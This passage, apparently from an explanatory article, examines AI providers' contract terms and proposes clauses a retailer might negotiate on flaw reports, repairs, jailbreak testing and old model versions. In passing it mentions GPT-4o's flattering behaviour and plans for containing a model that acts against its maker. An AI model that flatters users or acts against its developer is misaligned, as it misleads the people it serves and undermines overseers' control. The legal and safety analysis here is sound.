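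OpenAI's terms have similar gaps. The *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's business terms as giving no guarantee "that defects will be corrected". OpenAI's *Service Terms* also provide features in testing "as-is". A 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* does require OpenAI to email the customer if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. That wouldn't obviously cover a change like GPT-4o's flattery, since the model could still do everything it did before.

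The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five sold their services "as is", disclaimed warranties about quality and accuracy, and refused liability for most kinds of damage. Anthropic has kept the "as is" clause, but its terms have improved in one respect. In 2023 a business customer had to protect Anthropic against essentially any claim connected with the customer's access, even if the customer had kept to the terms. The customer now has to do so only for claims about its own data or forbidden uses, and Anthropic in turn defends paying customers against claims that its models infringe someone's intellectual property.

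### Clauses to ask for

A retailer with some bargaining power could ask for more. The middle column gives reasons that a provider might plausibly offer for refusing.

| Clause | Why a provider might refuse | A version it might accept |
|---|---|---|
| A person answers every flaw report within five working days | Thousands of customers would send vague complaints | Only for reports with steps to reproduce the flaw and a failure rate |
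| The provider repairs a confirmed flaw within 30 days | Nobody can guarantee that a model will stop failing | Within 30 days, a repair or a written statement that none is planned |
| The provider lists every version and host with the flaw | The list would help attackers | It goes only to affected customers, in confidence |
| The customer may test with forbidden requests | Attackers could claim to be testing | Only from a named account on agreed dates |
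| The old version stays available for 90 days after its replacement | Every extra model costs money to run | The customer pays for the extension |
| The customer doesn't have to defend the provider over a flaw it has already reported | The customer controls who uses its product | Only if the customer has added the safeguards the provider recommends |

Some of these reasons are good. Anthropic says that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number, so it can't keep all of them. Its claim that no provider can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks also seems right, and every provider would break a contract that required a failure rate of zero. Scott reports a lawyer's comment that a company may face a claim for deceptive marketing if it makes a very specific safety promise and fails to keep it. The lawyer was talking about plans for containing a model that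 acts against its maker, but a company's lawyers could say the same about repair times.

The provider could also argue that each customer knows its own product best and should add its own filter. For a refund agent, that is partly true. But if the provider can rely on its customers to handle the failure, it has less reason to repair the model. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, by one of the researchers involved, describes a mathematical model of this problem with two firms, an AI developer and a company that builds on its technology. If the law sets a weak safety requirement for the second firm alone, the developer may cut its own safety effort by more than the second firm adds, leaving the product less safe than with no rule. Suitable requirements for both firms can avoid this, and in some cases leave both better off. The result is theoretical,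 but it is a reason to place some duty on the provider as well.

If the retailer can get only one of these clauses, it should choose the one requiring a written answer within 30 days. Answering takes the provider little effort and doesn't require a repair, which may be impossible. If Anthropic had told its customers in August that it wouldn't fix Opus 4.6, they could have started testing Opus 5 the same week.
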